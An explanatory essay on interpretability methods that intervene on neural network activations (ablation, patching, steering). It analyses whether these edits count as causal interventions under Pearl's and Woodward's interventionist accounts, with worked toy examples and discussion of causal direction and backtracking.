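# Causal interpretation of interventions on internal activations in neural networks

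## What does it mean to intervene on a neural network's activations?

Intervening on a neural network's activations means changing some of its internal numbers while it processes an input. A neural network turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through many intermediate calculations. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that these calculations produce. A researcher can pause the network partway through, overwrite an activation, and run the remaining steps from the new value. If the output changes, researchers usually conclude that the activation was one of the causes of the output.

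Intervening on activations is a practice in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in the field had earlier relied on probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word. Editing the activations is meant to test whether the network uses the information. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) date the first hints of the current wave of such work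 to 2017 and 2018, and its wider spread to 2020, when Vig and colleagues scored individual neurons and other components by their causal importance.

This work usually takes its notion of cause from interventionism, a philosophical account developed around experiments on physical and social systems, where someone acts first and the effects follow. Whether that notion applies to a calculation depends on what the calculation is and what the edits do to it.

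### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments concern language models, and nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first converts the token at each position into a vector, which then goes through a stack of perhaps a few dozen layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it.

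*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Layers affect one another through the stream, which does no processing itself. What an early layer adds stays in the sum, available to every later layer, unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative.

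A layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information between positions. For each token it computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets a weight, and the output at a position is the weighted sum of the values. This is how the vector at the last word of "The Colosseum is in" comes to contain anything about the Colosseum. A layer has several such mechanisms side by side, called attention heads. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the whole update as

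$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $z_t^l$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a_t^l$ is the output of attention and $m_t^l$ is the output of the MLP. After the last layer the network converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Attention in these models uses causal masking, which means the calculation at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. A change to the stream at the fifth token can therefore alter later layers at the fifth, sixth and seventh tokens, but nothing at the fourth.

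A forward pass is one complete computation from input to output. To generate text, the model runs a forward pass, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from pass to pass, while the activations depend on the input. All the edits below change activations during a pass without changing the weights.

### The common edits

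Ablation is the least selective edit. It aims to remove an activation's contribution by replacing the activation with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and the researcher then checks which behaviour breaks. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled, since zero is not a special value for an activation. Their larger objection is that ablation removes too much at once. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Ablating an activation that matters for any of these can make the answer wrong, and the researcher won't know which one was affected.

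Activation patching is a more selective intervention that replaces an activation in one forward pass with the value recorded in another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but substitutes the saved Louvre value at one chosen place, such as the MLP output of a single layer. The rest of the pass proceeds as usual. The researcher compares the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the unpatched run, then repeats the procedure at the next layer. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift towards "Paris" suggests that the patched activations help process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead identify activations that help process the language.

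*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines an intervention on the network's computational graph as computing every component before the chosen one normally, then setting the chosen one to a new value. Every component that takes the chosen one as an input then receives the new value. Edge patching is a finer version that changes the value for only one downstream component, while the others still receive the original value.

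The terminology is inconsistent. Activation patching is also called interchange intervention, resample ablation and, in some papers, causal tracing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as a type of ablation, though it acknowledges that "patching" usually suggests altering an activation and "ablation" suggests deleting it.

The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Suppose one prompt (the clean prompt) produces the behaviour of interest and a similar one (the corrupted prompt) doesn't. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean value was needed to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can give different results. If component C responds only when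 A and B are both present, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough to activate C, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, but corrupting A alone does no damage because B still activates C. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

Researchers often report the outcome as a fraction. Let $g$ be a score for the behaviour, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the recovery from a patch into the corrupted run as

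$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}}$$

and clips it to lie between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that the patch restored none of the clean behaviour, and 1 means that it restored all of it.

Steering adds a vector to an activation rather than replacing it. If $h$ is the residual stream at some layer and position, the edit is $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength. The vector is often the average activation on one group of texts minus the average on a contrasting group. *Steering Awareness* (2025) takes the activation on a prompt of the form "Tell me about" some concept, subtracts the average over 152 neutral words, and adds the resulting vector about two-thirds of the way up the network, at the last token of the prompt. When the vector represents a concept, as here, the edit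 is also called concept injection.

Other experiments intervene at more points. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding emotion vectors at three layers, at every token position, and again at every step of text generation. This is done with a hook, a function that intercepts a layer's output before the next layer receives it. Later layers process the sum as they would any other value of the residual stream. The same vector can have different effects in different places because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, its effect on the output depends on the activation that was already there and on the computation that follows.

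Steering also differs from patching in that the edited value is a sum that may never have occurred in a real forward pass, whereas a patched value is taken from one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore treats it as an open hypothesis that successful steering amounts to inserting the vector a correct prompt would have produced, and compares steering with patches of that vector to test this.

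The last common edit is patching restricted to a subspace. An activation vector may carry several pieces of information in different directions, and a researcher may want to swap only one of them. The simplest case is to swap a few chosen neurons, which are single coordinates of the vector. But as Mueller and colleagues explain, interpretable features often lie along directions that mix many coordinates. Finding those directions takes extra tools, such as a classifier fitted to the activations.

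Suppose the run under study has the activation (4, 1), the other run has (2, 7), and the hypothesis is that the network uses the sum of the two coordinates. The researcher wants the sum from the other run, which is 9, and everything else from the run under study, in this case the difference between the coordinates, which is 3. The patched activation is (6, 3). Its sum is 9 and its difference is 3, and neither coordinate matches the one in either run. For a general direction, given by a vector $u$ of length one, the rule is

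$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \big(u \cdot h_{\text{other}} - u \cdot h\big)\,u$$

Intervening on a network's activations is the main way to test causal abstraction, the claim that a simple model and the network give matching results under matching interventions.

### A network as a structural causal model

Researchers use a formalism from statistics, the structural causal model, to describe these edits as causal. A structural causal model consists of endogenous variables, each with an equation for computing its value from other variables, and exogenous variables, whose values the model does not explain.

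Each equation in a structural causal model shows how the variable on its left depends causally on the variables on its right, so rearranging the equation can change its causal meaning. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with a disease and its symptom. The equation is $y = \beta x + u$, where $x$ is the severity of the disease, $y$ is the severity of the symptom and $u$ is all the other influences on the symptom. Algebra permits the rearrangement $x = (y - u)/\beta$, which has the same solutions but seems to make the symptom an influence on the disease. The geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with this problem in the 1920s by drawing an arrow from disease to symptom next to the equation. In a structural causal model, the arrows run from the variables on the right of each equation to the variable on its left.

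Pearl's operation do($X = x_0$) replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x_0$ and leaves every other equation alone, so changes spread only forward along the arrows, from causes to effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If some outside means sets the flame to low, regardless of the gas and the igniter, the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays high because its equation doesn't include the flame.

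McGrath and colleagues interpret a neural network the same way. The input is exogenous. The activations and the output are endogenous, and the equation for each is the calculation the network uses to compute it. An arrow runs from one activation to another if the second is computed directly from the first. Ablation and patching are then do operations that set an activation to a constant, which can be zero, an average or a recorded value. Steering fits a little less neatly because it adds $\alpha v$ to the activation's equation instead of replacing the equation with a constant, so the activation still depends on what came before.

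This causal reading is unusually secure in one way, because someone who studies a network knows all its equations, including every weight, and doesn't have to guess at them and defend the guess as an epidemiologist does. They can also read every variable and intervene as often as they like. McGrath and colleagues point out that the difficulty is instead that a network has an enormous number of parameters, and only its input and output have obvious meanings.

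The do operation replaces an equation with a fixed value, whether or not any process could bring that value about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls this a setting intervention. The stricter possibility-constrained intervention must also be coherently possible and meet stated causal conditions.

### Interventionism

Interventionism is the view that X causes Y if some suitable manipulation of X would change Y. A manipulation is suitable, roughly, if it changes X and any effect it has on Y comes through X. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle's position doesn't cause storms, even though it predicts them.

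In 1971 the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright wrote that to think of a relation as causal is to think of it "under the aspect of (possible) action". This made human agency central, so he had difficulty accounting for causes that nobody can bring about, such as volcanic eruptions. Popa, in *Causality, Human Action, and Experimentation*, argues that he was nonetheless closer to the modern view than its adherents allow, because his model was the controlled experiment, in which someone outside a closed system changes a state that would not otherwise have changed and watches what the system does next. From the 1990s Pearl formalized intervention with structural equations and the do operation. James Woodward's 2003 version spells out the causal conditions that a manipulation has to meet, whether or not anyone carries it out. A drawback is that the account no longer explains causation in terms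 of something else, since an intervention is itself a causal notion.

Von Wright's experimenter acts and then watches what the system does next. Pearl's equations contain no clock.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has one input, two activations and one output:

$$h_1 = 2x \qquad h_2 = h_1 + 3 \qquad y = 10 - h_2 + h_1$$

The first activation, $h_1$, affects the output both directly and through $h_2$. An input of 1 gives $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 5$ and $y = 7$. An input of 3 gives $h_1 = 6$, $h_2 = 9$ and again $y = 7$. To patch $h_2$, we record its value of 9 from the second run, then repeat the first run with $h_2$ set to 9 instead of 5. The output is now 10 − 9 + 2 = 3.

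| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$, no edit | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| $x = 3$, no edit | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| $x = 1$, $h_2$ set to 9 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| $x = 1$, $h_1$ set to 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| $x = 1$, $h_1$ set to 6 and $h_2$ held at 5 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Ablating $h_2$ to zero in the first run gives $y = 12$. Steering $h_2$ by adding 4 lowers $y$ by 4 for any input. Patching in 9 lowers $y$ by 4 when the input is 1 but changes nothing when the input is 3, because $h_2$ is already 9.

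Without any edits, the output of this network is always 7. Substituting the second equation into the third gives $y = 10 - (h_1 + 3) + h_1 = 7$, so someone who only observed the network would see $h_2$ vary while $y$ stayed constant, and would find no correlation between them. Patching $h_1$ doesn't change the output either, because raising it by 4 adds 4 directly and subtracts 4 through $h_2$. The last row of the table reveals the direct contribution by holding $h_2$ at its old value. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model with the same kind of cancellation, which they call erasure, and they found something like it in a language model with 7 billion parameters. In that model, late MLP layers often lower the score of the most likely next token, and they lower it less when an ablation has removed the attention output that was raising it.

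So the patch to $h_2$ reveals a dependence that observation does not, by pairing $h_1 = 2$ with $h_2 = 9$, a combination that no input to this network produces. The output of 3 depends on leaving $h_1$ at 2. The equation $h_2 = h_1 + 3$ is algebraically equivalent to $h_1 = h_2 - 3$, and both hold in every unedited run. If the second were the structural equation, setting $h_2$ to 9 would raise $h_1$ to 6 and the output would remain 7.

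The computer had already computed $h_1$ when $h_2$ was patched, but this order isn't necessary. Someone working by hand could set $h_2 = 9$ first, then compute $h_1 = 2$ from the input, and still get 3. What, then, justifies inferring "$h_2$ causes $y$" from "patching $h_2$ changed the output from 7 to 3", and does time play any part in that inference?

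## Does editing an activation meet the interventionist definition of an intervention?

Setting $h_2$ to 9 in the small network above is an intervention by Pearl's definition, because it replaces the equation for $h_2$ and leaves the equations for $h_1$ and $y$ unchanged.

This only works if one equation can change without disturbing the others, a property philosophers call modularity. Nancy Cartwright doubts that all causal systems have it. Her example, recounted in Strandin's *Taking Control* (2020), is a car engine. Several factors determine how much fuel is in the combustion chamber, and the influence of each depends on the chamber's shape, so altering one mechanism alters the others.

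A neural network computes its activations in separate steps, so a researcher can overwrite the result of one step without changing the other steps. Edits to weights are less selective because a transformer applies the same weights at every token position. Changing one weight in an MLP changes the equations at all positions.

### Woodward's four conditions

Woodward defines when a manipulation I of a variable X counts as an intervention with respect to a suspected effect Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions, listed here with an everyday case for each.

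- **M1: I is the only cause of X.** Someone who grips a barometer's needle and holds it in place meets this condition, because the air pressure no longer moves the needle. Someone who only nudges the needle while the pressure still acts on it does not.
- **M2: I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.** Suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because they expect treatment to help. Giving the drug affected their recovery, but not through the drug's action in the body. This is the placebo effect.
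- **M3: No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.** An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to put the needle violates this condition. The needle's position will still go with storms, because the pressure influences both the experimenter's choice and the weather.
- **M4: I leaves unchanged every cause of Y that is not on the path from I through X to Y.** A gardener fertilises a plot on the day a drought happens to break. The plants grow, but the rain changed at the same time as the fertiliser.

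X then causes Y if some intervention on X with respect to Y would change Y. A freely chosen action isn't necessarily an intervention, as the experimenter in the M3 example shows. M4 overlaps with the conditions before it. Strandin explains that if every correlation has a causal explanation, M4 requires only that I and Y have no common cause. Unlike the earlier conditions, M4 also excludes coincidences like the gardener's.

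### Overwriting an activation and adding to it

Ablation and patching satisfy M1 because they cut the edited variable off from its previous causes, which makes them hard interventions. Steering leaves those causes in place, so it is a soft intervention and does not satisfy M1. For example, adding 4 to $h_2$ gives $h_2 = h_1 + 7$, which still depends on $h_1$.

In a vision-language model that assesses hazards, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) multiplies chosen activations by a number $s$. The intervention is hard when $s = 0$, because the activations become zero for every input. It is soft when $s = 0.5$ or $s = 2$, because the activations become half or double what the network computed.

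Soft interventions can still support causal claims. The Encyclopedia's example is an experiment that gives people random amounts of extra income. Their total income still depends on their jobs, but the random part is unrelated to their jobs, so any effect of the random part is an effect of income. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines worked out what such experiments can establish, and Strandin notes that Woodward has since relaxed the requirement to cut off X's other causes. Steering's failure to meet M1 therefore matters little. Adding 4 to $h_2$ lowers $y$ by 4 at every input, which is as good evidence as the patch that $h_2$ affects $y$.

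Additive steering still differs from a hard intervention, which sets a variable to a fixed value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a more general kind of edit called an interventional, which is a rule that takes a variable's old equation and returns a new one. "Add 4 to whatever the network computes" is such a rule. A later hard intervention on a variable always cancels the earlier one, so setting $h_2$ to 9 twice is the same as setting it once. Geiger and colleagues treat this as part of what makes hard interventions modular. Additive steering lacks this property, because adding 4 twice adds 8.

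Whether an edit satisfies M1 also depends on what the researcher takes X to be. Suppose a patch overwrites the output of one MLP with a recorded value $m'$. The residual stream after that layer is then

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m'$$

The edit is a hard intervention on the MLP's output, which no longer depends on anything earlier in the run. It is a soft intervention on the stream, which still depends on earlier computation through the other two terms.

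Subspace patching works similarly. In the earlier example, the patch changed (4, 1) to (6, 3) by setting the sum of the coordinates to 9 and keeping their difference, d. The sum no longer depends on the input, but each coordinate still does, because the patched coordinates are (9 + d)/2 and (9 − d)/2. Geiger and colleagues handle this by rewriting the network with the sum and difference as its coordinates, which makes the patch an ordinary hard intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) likewise describes patching single neurons as subspace patching along the neurons' own axes.

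### What else a patch carries

If X is the whole activation, M2 holds almost automatically. The edit changes values in one place and affects later steps only through those values, so nothing corresponds to the patient's expectations. But researchers usually want to make claims about what the activation represents, such as the identity of a landmark, and M2 is much harder to satisfy for those claims. Copying an activation from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" also replaces anything else that differs between the two activations. The Louvre is a museum and has a French name, and either fact might raise the score of "Paris" whether or not the activation represents which building it is.

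In the two-coordinate example, patching the whole vector can mislead. Suppose the output is the first coordinate minus the second, so it does not depend on the sum. Patching the whole vector replaces (4, 1) with (2, 7), and the output goes from 3 to −5. A researcher who thinks of this patch as raising the sum from 5 to 9 will wrongly conclude that the sum affects the output. The subspace patch avoids this mistake because it gives (6, 3), which raises the sum to 9 but leaves the output at 3.

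Subspace patching helps only if the chosen direction carries only the intended content. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a steering vector may improve one behaviour while activating an unintended correlated feature elsewhere. If the angry texts used to build an "anger" vector are shorter than the calm ones, the average difference between the groups can include length as well as anger.

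*FearCaut-Qwen* matches each target neuron with a control neuron in the same layer whose average absolute activation is within 10% of the target's, or the nearest available if there is none. It edits these control neurons too, and repeats the draw twenty times. If the controls had the same effect as the targets, the effect would come from the amount of signal removed rather than from which neurons carried it. This check can't separate two pieces of content that the target neurons carry together.

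*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention can't causally explain a network's output, because nobody can intervene on attention without changing other variables. M1 to M4 don't require all other variables to stay the same. Variables downstream of X may change, and overwriting the attention weights leaves those upstream unchanged.

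The objection is stronger against edits to a single attention weight. The attention weights at a position sum to one, so raising one means either lowering others or leaving a set of weights that the attention formula could never produce. Treating the whole set as one variable is safer.

### How researchers choose the edit

M3 concerns where the edit comes from. A steering vector has to come from some set of activations, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats the choice of that set as separate from how to add the vector. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes existing methods as estimating their edits from a source set and a target set of inputs.

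Suppose a researcher builds a "refusal" vector from prompts that a model refused and prompts that it answered, and the refused ones were mostly about weapons, so the topic helped determine the vector. If the researcher then steers on prompts about weapons and compares the results with unsteered prompts about cooking, the topic also affects the output through routes other than the edit. This is the same mistake as checking the air pressure before moving a barometer's needle. The researcher can avoid it by comparing steered and unsteered outputs for the same prompt, because the topic is then the same in both.

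Steering that depends on the input raises the same problem. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* proposes steering only when necessary, so the strength of the edit depends on the prompt. Across prompts, stronger edits will be correlated with the prompt features that triggered them.

Researchers may also choose a direction because it worked. Suppose someone tries a thousand directions on a few prompts and reports the one that changes the output most. The effect on those prompts is real, but some feature of them, such as a near tie between "Rome" and "Paris", may have made the output easy to change, and so influenced both the choice of direction and the result. The effect is likely to be smaller on new prompts. The result also does not show that the direction represents the intended concept, since the researcher selected it for its effect on the output.

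Asiaee offers a statistical correction for some of this, which lets researchers concentrate on promising or suspicious edits without biasing the average. If the claim concerns edits drawn with probabilities $\Pi$, but the researcher actually draws them with probabilities $q$, each result receives the weight

$$w = \frac{\Pi(I)}{q(I)}$$

Suppose the claim covers edits A and B equally, with average effects of 0.8 and 0.2, so the correct average is 0.5. The researcher finds A more interesting and tests it three times as often, so the plain average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. To correct this, each result is weighted by the edit's share of the claim divided by its share of the tests. The weights are 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 for A and 0.5/0.25 = 2 for B, and the weighted average is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The researcher may use all earlier results to choose the next edit, but has to choose it before seeing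 its result. The researcher also has to state clearly which edits the claim covers, and the correction doesn't show what a direction represents.

### Running the same input twice

Networks meet M4 more easily than most systems that scientists study. When a researcher reruns the same input with one activation changed, every activation that doesn't depend on the edited one keeps its value. In the small network, $h_1$ is 2 in both runs.

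A researcher who makes several edits at once can still wrongly attribute their combined effect to one of them. Random sampling of the next word can also change the text, so the researcher should use the same random numbers with and without the edit, or compare probabilities instead of words.

A researcher can also rerun a network exactly, and so observe its output on the same input both with and without an edit. As Asiaee notes, the input and the edit together determine the resulting activations and output. In most experiments, researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each subject. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, for example, so a clinical trial compares averages between groups.

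This makes it possible to measure an effect for a single case. Woodward's account defines the effect of changing X from $x'$ to $x$ as a difference between two outcomes in the same background circumstances $B$:

$$Y_{\text{do}(x),B} - Y_{\text{do}(x'),B}$$

In a network, $B$ includes the input. For an input of 1, setting $h_2$ to 9 gives an output of 3, and setting it to 5 gives 7, so the effect is −4. The researcher doesn't need to make the second edit, since $h_2$ is already 5 without intervention. Taking the difference matters because the output of 3 also reflects the contribution of $h_1$. Pearl's definition of a causal effect instead gives the outcome under the intervention, which includes the contributions of all other causes.

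Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to illustrate which claims such evidence supports. As with probes, an activation may predict refusal without influencing it, for example because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about the edit's effect on the tested prompts. The claim that this change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt is a counterfactual, and Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactuals largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems right for edits nobody has run, or when the researcher doesn't know which activations encode the concept. But if the claim specifies the prompt, the activation and the new value, the researcher can verify it by running the edit.

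Uncertainty remains about other prompts. Asiaee gives a simple bound for scores between 0 and 1: to estimate an average to within $\varepsilon$ with error probability $\delta$, it is enough to run

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

randomly drawn tests. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to 738. The bound applies only to the population from which the researcher drew the prompts and edits, so it wouldn't cover an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

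Reruns also make it easy to combine interventions. The Encyclopedia describes a gene that influences a trait and a backup gene that takes over when the first is inactive. Knocking out the first gene alone may not change the trait, so a geneticist also keeps the backup inactive. Woodward similarly distinguishes a total cause, where changing X changes Y overall, from a direct cause, where changing X changes Y while every other variable stays fixed. In the small network, $h_1$ is a direct cause of $y$ but not a total cause, because its two contributions cancel.

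### Setting a value and bringing it about

Even if an edit fits Pearl's definition, it is still unclear whether an intervention has to be possible. The Encyclopedia uses the moon and the tides to explain what "possible" might mean. With a setting intervention, someone changes the strength of the moon's pull in the equations and calculates the new tides, without explaining what changed the pull. A real process that changed the pull might violate M2. For example, moving the moon could take another massive body, whose own gravity would disturb the tides.

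Woodward still accepts that the moon's gravity causes the tides, because Newton's theory determines what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. A possibility-constrained intervention therefore needs a coherent description and a sound basis for working out its consequences, but it doesn't have to be physically achievable.

Setting interventions and possibility-constrained interventions can support different causal claims when no coherent description of the change exists. Let X be whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard, and let Y be whether it is warm-blooded. We can write an equation linking X and Y and set X from "kitten" to "lizard". Y changes, so a setting intervention implies that being a kitten causes warm-bloodedness. But nobody has a coherent idea of the same animal changing from a kitten into a lizard, so the causal claim fails under possibility-constrained interventions.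 A biologist would do better to look for genes or biochemical pathways that someone could change.

Interpretability research uses setting interventions. Joshi and colleagues write an edit as do($h := \tilde{h}$), which allows values that no input could produce. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) defines a counterfactual activation as one that a component would not naturally have on the given input. Some edits move activations far from their natural values. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* found that effective steering vectors in two language models were 77 and 26 times the size of the median natural change.

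For individual activations, the choice between the two notions of intervention makes little difference. Any number the computer can store is a coherent value, and the hook sets it through a real process, without side effects like those a massive body would have on the tides. Geiger and colleagues contrast this perfect precision with what scientists can do to brains, economies or the weather. Neither notion settles whether we can learn much about the unedited network from an edited state.

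The choice matters more for variables that the computer doesn't store separately. Someone can write down an assignment that sets "the landmark the model has in mind" to the Louvre while leaving every activation unchanged, but no process could carry it out, just as none could turn the kitten into a lizard. Using setting interventions to define causation also makes more relationships count as causal. The Encyclopedia observes that in physics this tends to include any case where a law makes one quantity depend on another, even the spins of entangled particles, where most physicists deny causation. A network consists entirely of equations, so by the same standard every dependence in it would count as causal.

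### Is the definition circular?

Intervening on X means causing X to change, so defining causation in terms of interventions looks circular. The Encyclopedia concedes that critics have, if anything, understated this problem, since all four conditions mention causes. Woodward replies that the conditions concern relations other than whether X causes Y, such as whether I causes X and whether I affects Y other than through X. An experimenter can know about those other relations and still learn something new about X and Y. Pearl's definition is more vulnerable to the circularity objection, because the mechanisms an intervention must leave unchanged include the one, if any, that connects X to Y.

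Critics have replied that this leaves the problem unsolved. In Strandin's account of the debate, Michael Baumgartner argues that checking whether I causes X requires an intervention on I, which requires a further intervention, and so on without end. Henk de Regt accepts Woodward's defence for a theory of how to test causal claims, but not for a theory of what they mean. Strandin similarly concludes that the theory can't define causation but can justify causal inferences from experiments.

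Researchers who edit activations mostly need a theory of testing, and for them Baumgartner's regress stops at the program. They know that the hook sets $h_2$ because they wrote it, and they can inspect the code to see which later steps read $h_2$, so they need no further experiment. But this assumes that the steps of a program are causes and effects, although people can run some calculations backwards and could read M1 to M4 as describing mathematical dependence instead. The conditions can't settle the matter because they take the notion of a cause for granted. They also don't specify whether a cause must come before its effect.

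## Can interventionism tell cause from effect without appealing to time?

Neither Pearl's definition of an intervention nor Woodward's M1 to M4 mentions time. Woodward's conditions are directional, because the intervention I must cause the change in X and not the other way round. But as Woodward points out in *Flagpoles anyone?* (2022), nothing in them requires I to happen before X. The definition allows I to happen after X, or the two to have no order in time.

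Woodward thinks it is an advantage that interventionism doesn't require causes to come before their effects. Some physical theories, such as Wheeler and Feynman's absorber theory of radiation, are often interpreted as allowing causes to come after their effects. These theories may be false, but they aren't obviously incoherent, and a definition that required causes to come first would rule them out before considering the physics. It would also make "causes precede effects" true by definition, when we would like to explain why it is true. And researchers often need to find a causal direction among variables that have no clear dates, such as a country's output over a quarter or a person's character traits.

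If time doesn't distinguish cause from effect, something else has to.

### Running the calculation backwards

In the example of the moon and the tides, a setting intervention puts a new value for the moon's pull into an equation and calculates the new tides. But one can also solve the equation for the moon's pull, put in higher tides, and calculate a stronger pull. If intervening only means plugging in a value and calculating what follows, the tides cause the moon's pull as much as it causes them. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock noticed this problem, as Woodward reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*.

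The same thing happens with earlier and later states. Laws of physics that let us calculate next week's state of the universe from today's often let us calculate last week's too. Changing today's state in the equations then changes last week's, but nobody concludes that today's state caused last week's.

Pearl's do operation avoids this only because each structural equation already has a direction, from the variables on its right to the one on its left. The operation preserves that direction but doesn't explain where it came from.

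Woodward answers Hitchcock with the possibility constraint. There are possible interventions on the moon's pull that would change the tides, but no possible intervention on the tides would change the moon's pull. For example, if engineers built a barrier across a bay, the tides behind it would change but the moon's pull would not (ignoring the tiny effect that tides have on the moon's orbit).

This answer relies on some knowledge of causal direction. Suppose a defender of the backward reading proposes instead to raise the tides by pushing the moon closer. The tides and the moon's pull would both change, but the push wouldn't count as an intervention on the tides with respect to the moon. It violates M2 because it affects the moon's pull by a route that bypasses the tides. To know that, one has to know that the push affects the tides through the moon, rather than the moon through the tides.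 Woodward concedes that the asymmetry is "in a sense built into" M1 to M4.

The barrier is still informative, because the experimenter needs to know how it acts but not whether the tides affect the moon. Woodward replies to the charge of circularity in the same way. So the possibility constraint lets someone who knows the direction of one causal relation discover the direction of another. It can't help someone who doesn't know the direction of any, and Woodward accepts in *Flagpoles anyone?* that his account will not fully satisfy a reader puzzled by causal direction itself.

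The constraint also creates a problem when a model covers the whole universe. Nothing outside the universe could intervene on its state, so Pearl holds that causation disappears from such a model, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is controversial. If he is right, the constraint blocks the claim that today's state of the universe will cause next week's, as well as the claim that it caused last week's.

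### Backtracking

Suppose a barometer's needle points to "fair". One could argue that if it had pointed to "storm", there would have been a storm, because the needle would have pointed there only if the air pressure had been low, and low pressure would have brought a storm. Backtracking is reasoning of this kind, from a changed effect to what its causes would have had to be. It is a sensible way to use a barometer, but a theory that defined causation by backtracking would imply that barometer needles cause storms.

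David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, excluded most backtracking with a rule for comparing possible worlds. To find out what would have happened if the needle had pointed to "storm", we look at the worlds most similar to ours in which it did. Similarity depends, in order of importance, on avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, matching our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and avoiding small, local violations. In the most similar world, then, everything happens as it actually did until a "small miracle" shifts the needle, so the pressure stays high and there is no storm.

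Lewis's rule isn't stated in terms of past or future either. He argued in 1979 that the asymmetry comes from contingent facts about our world. A small miracle can make a world diverge from ours, but making it match ours again would take a large one, because even a needle's movement leaves many traces that would all have to be erased. Keeping the past and changing the future therefore takes a smaller miracle than the reverse. Whether physics supports this argument depends partly on thermodynamics.

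Interventionists exclude backtracking by breaking the arrow from the pressure to the needle. Like Lewis's miracle, this changes the needle without changing the pressure that normally moves it. But Lewis wanted to define causation in non-causal terms, whereas an interventionist has to know which equation determines the needle before replacing it.

Interventionism and Lewis's rule can disagree about what would have happened. In an example from the Encyclopedia's notes, C causes E both directly and through many intermediate events, and the question is whether E would have happened if none of the intermediate events had. An interventionist breaks every arrow from C to an intermediate event, leaves C in place, and concludes that E would still have happened. Under Lewis's rule, each broken arrow requires a miracle, so if there are enough of them, a world in which a single miracle prevents C is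 more similar to ours, and in that world E doesn't happen. Ablation experiments use the interventionist method. A researcher who ablates twenty attention heads that all read the same earlier activation leaves that activation unchanged and observes the output without the heads.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) later made backtracking a formal procedure. The imagined case keeps all the causal laws of the actual case but has different background conditions. An intervention instead keeps the background conditions and replaces a law. For a neural network, the laws are the equations for the activations, and the background condition is the input.

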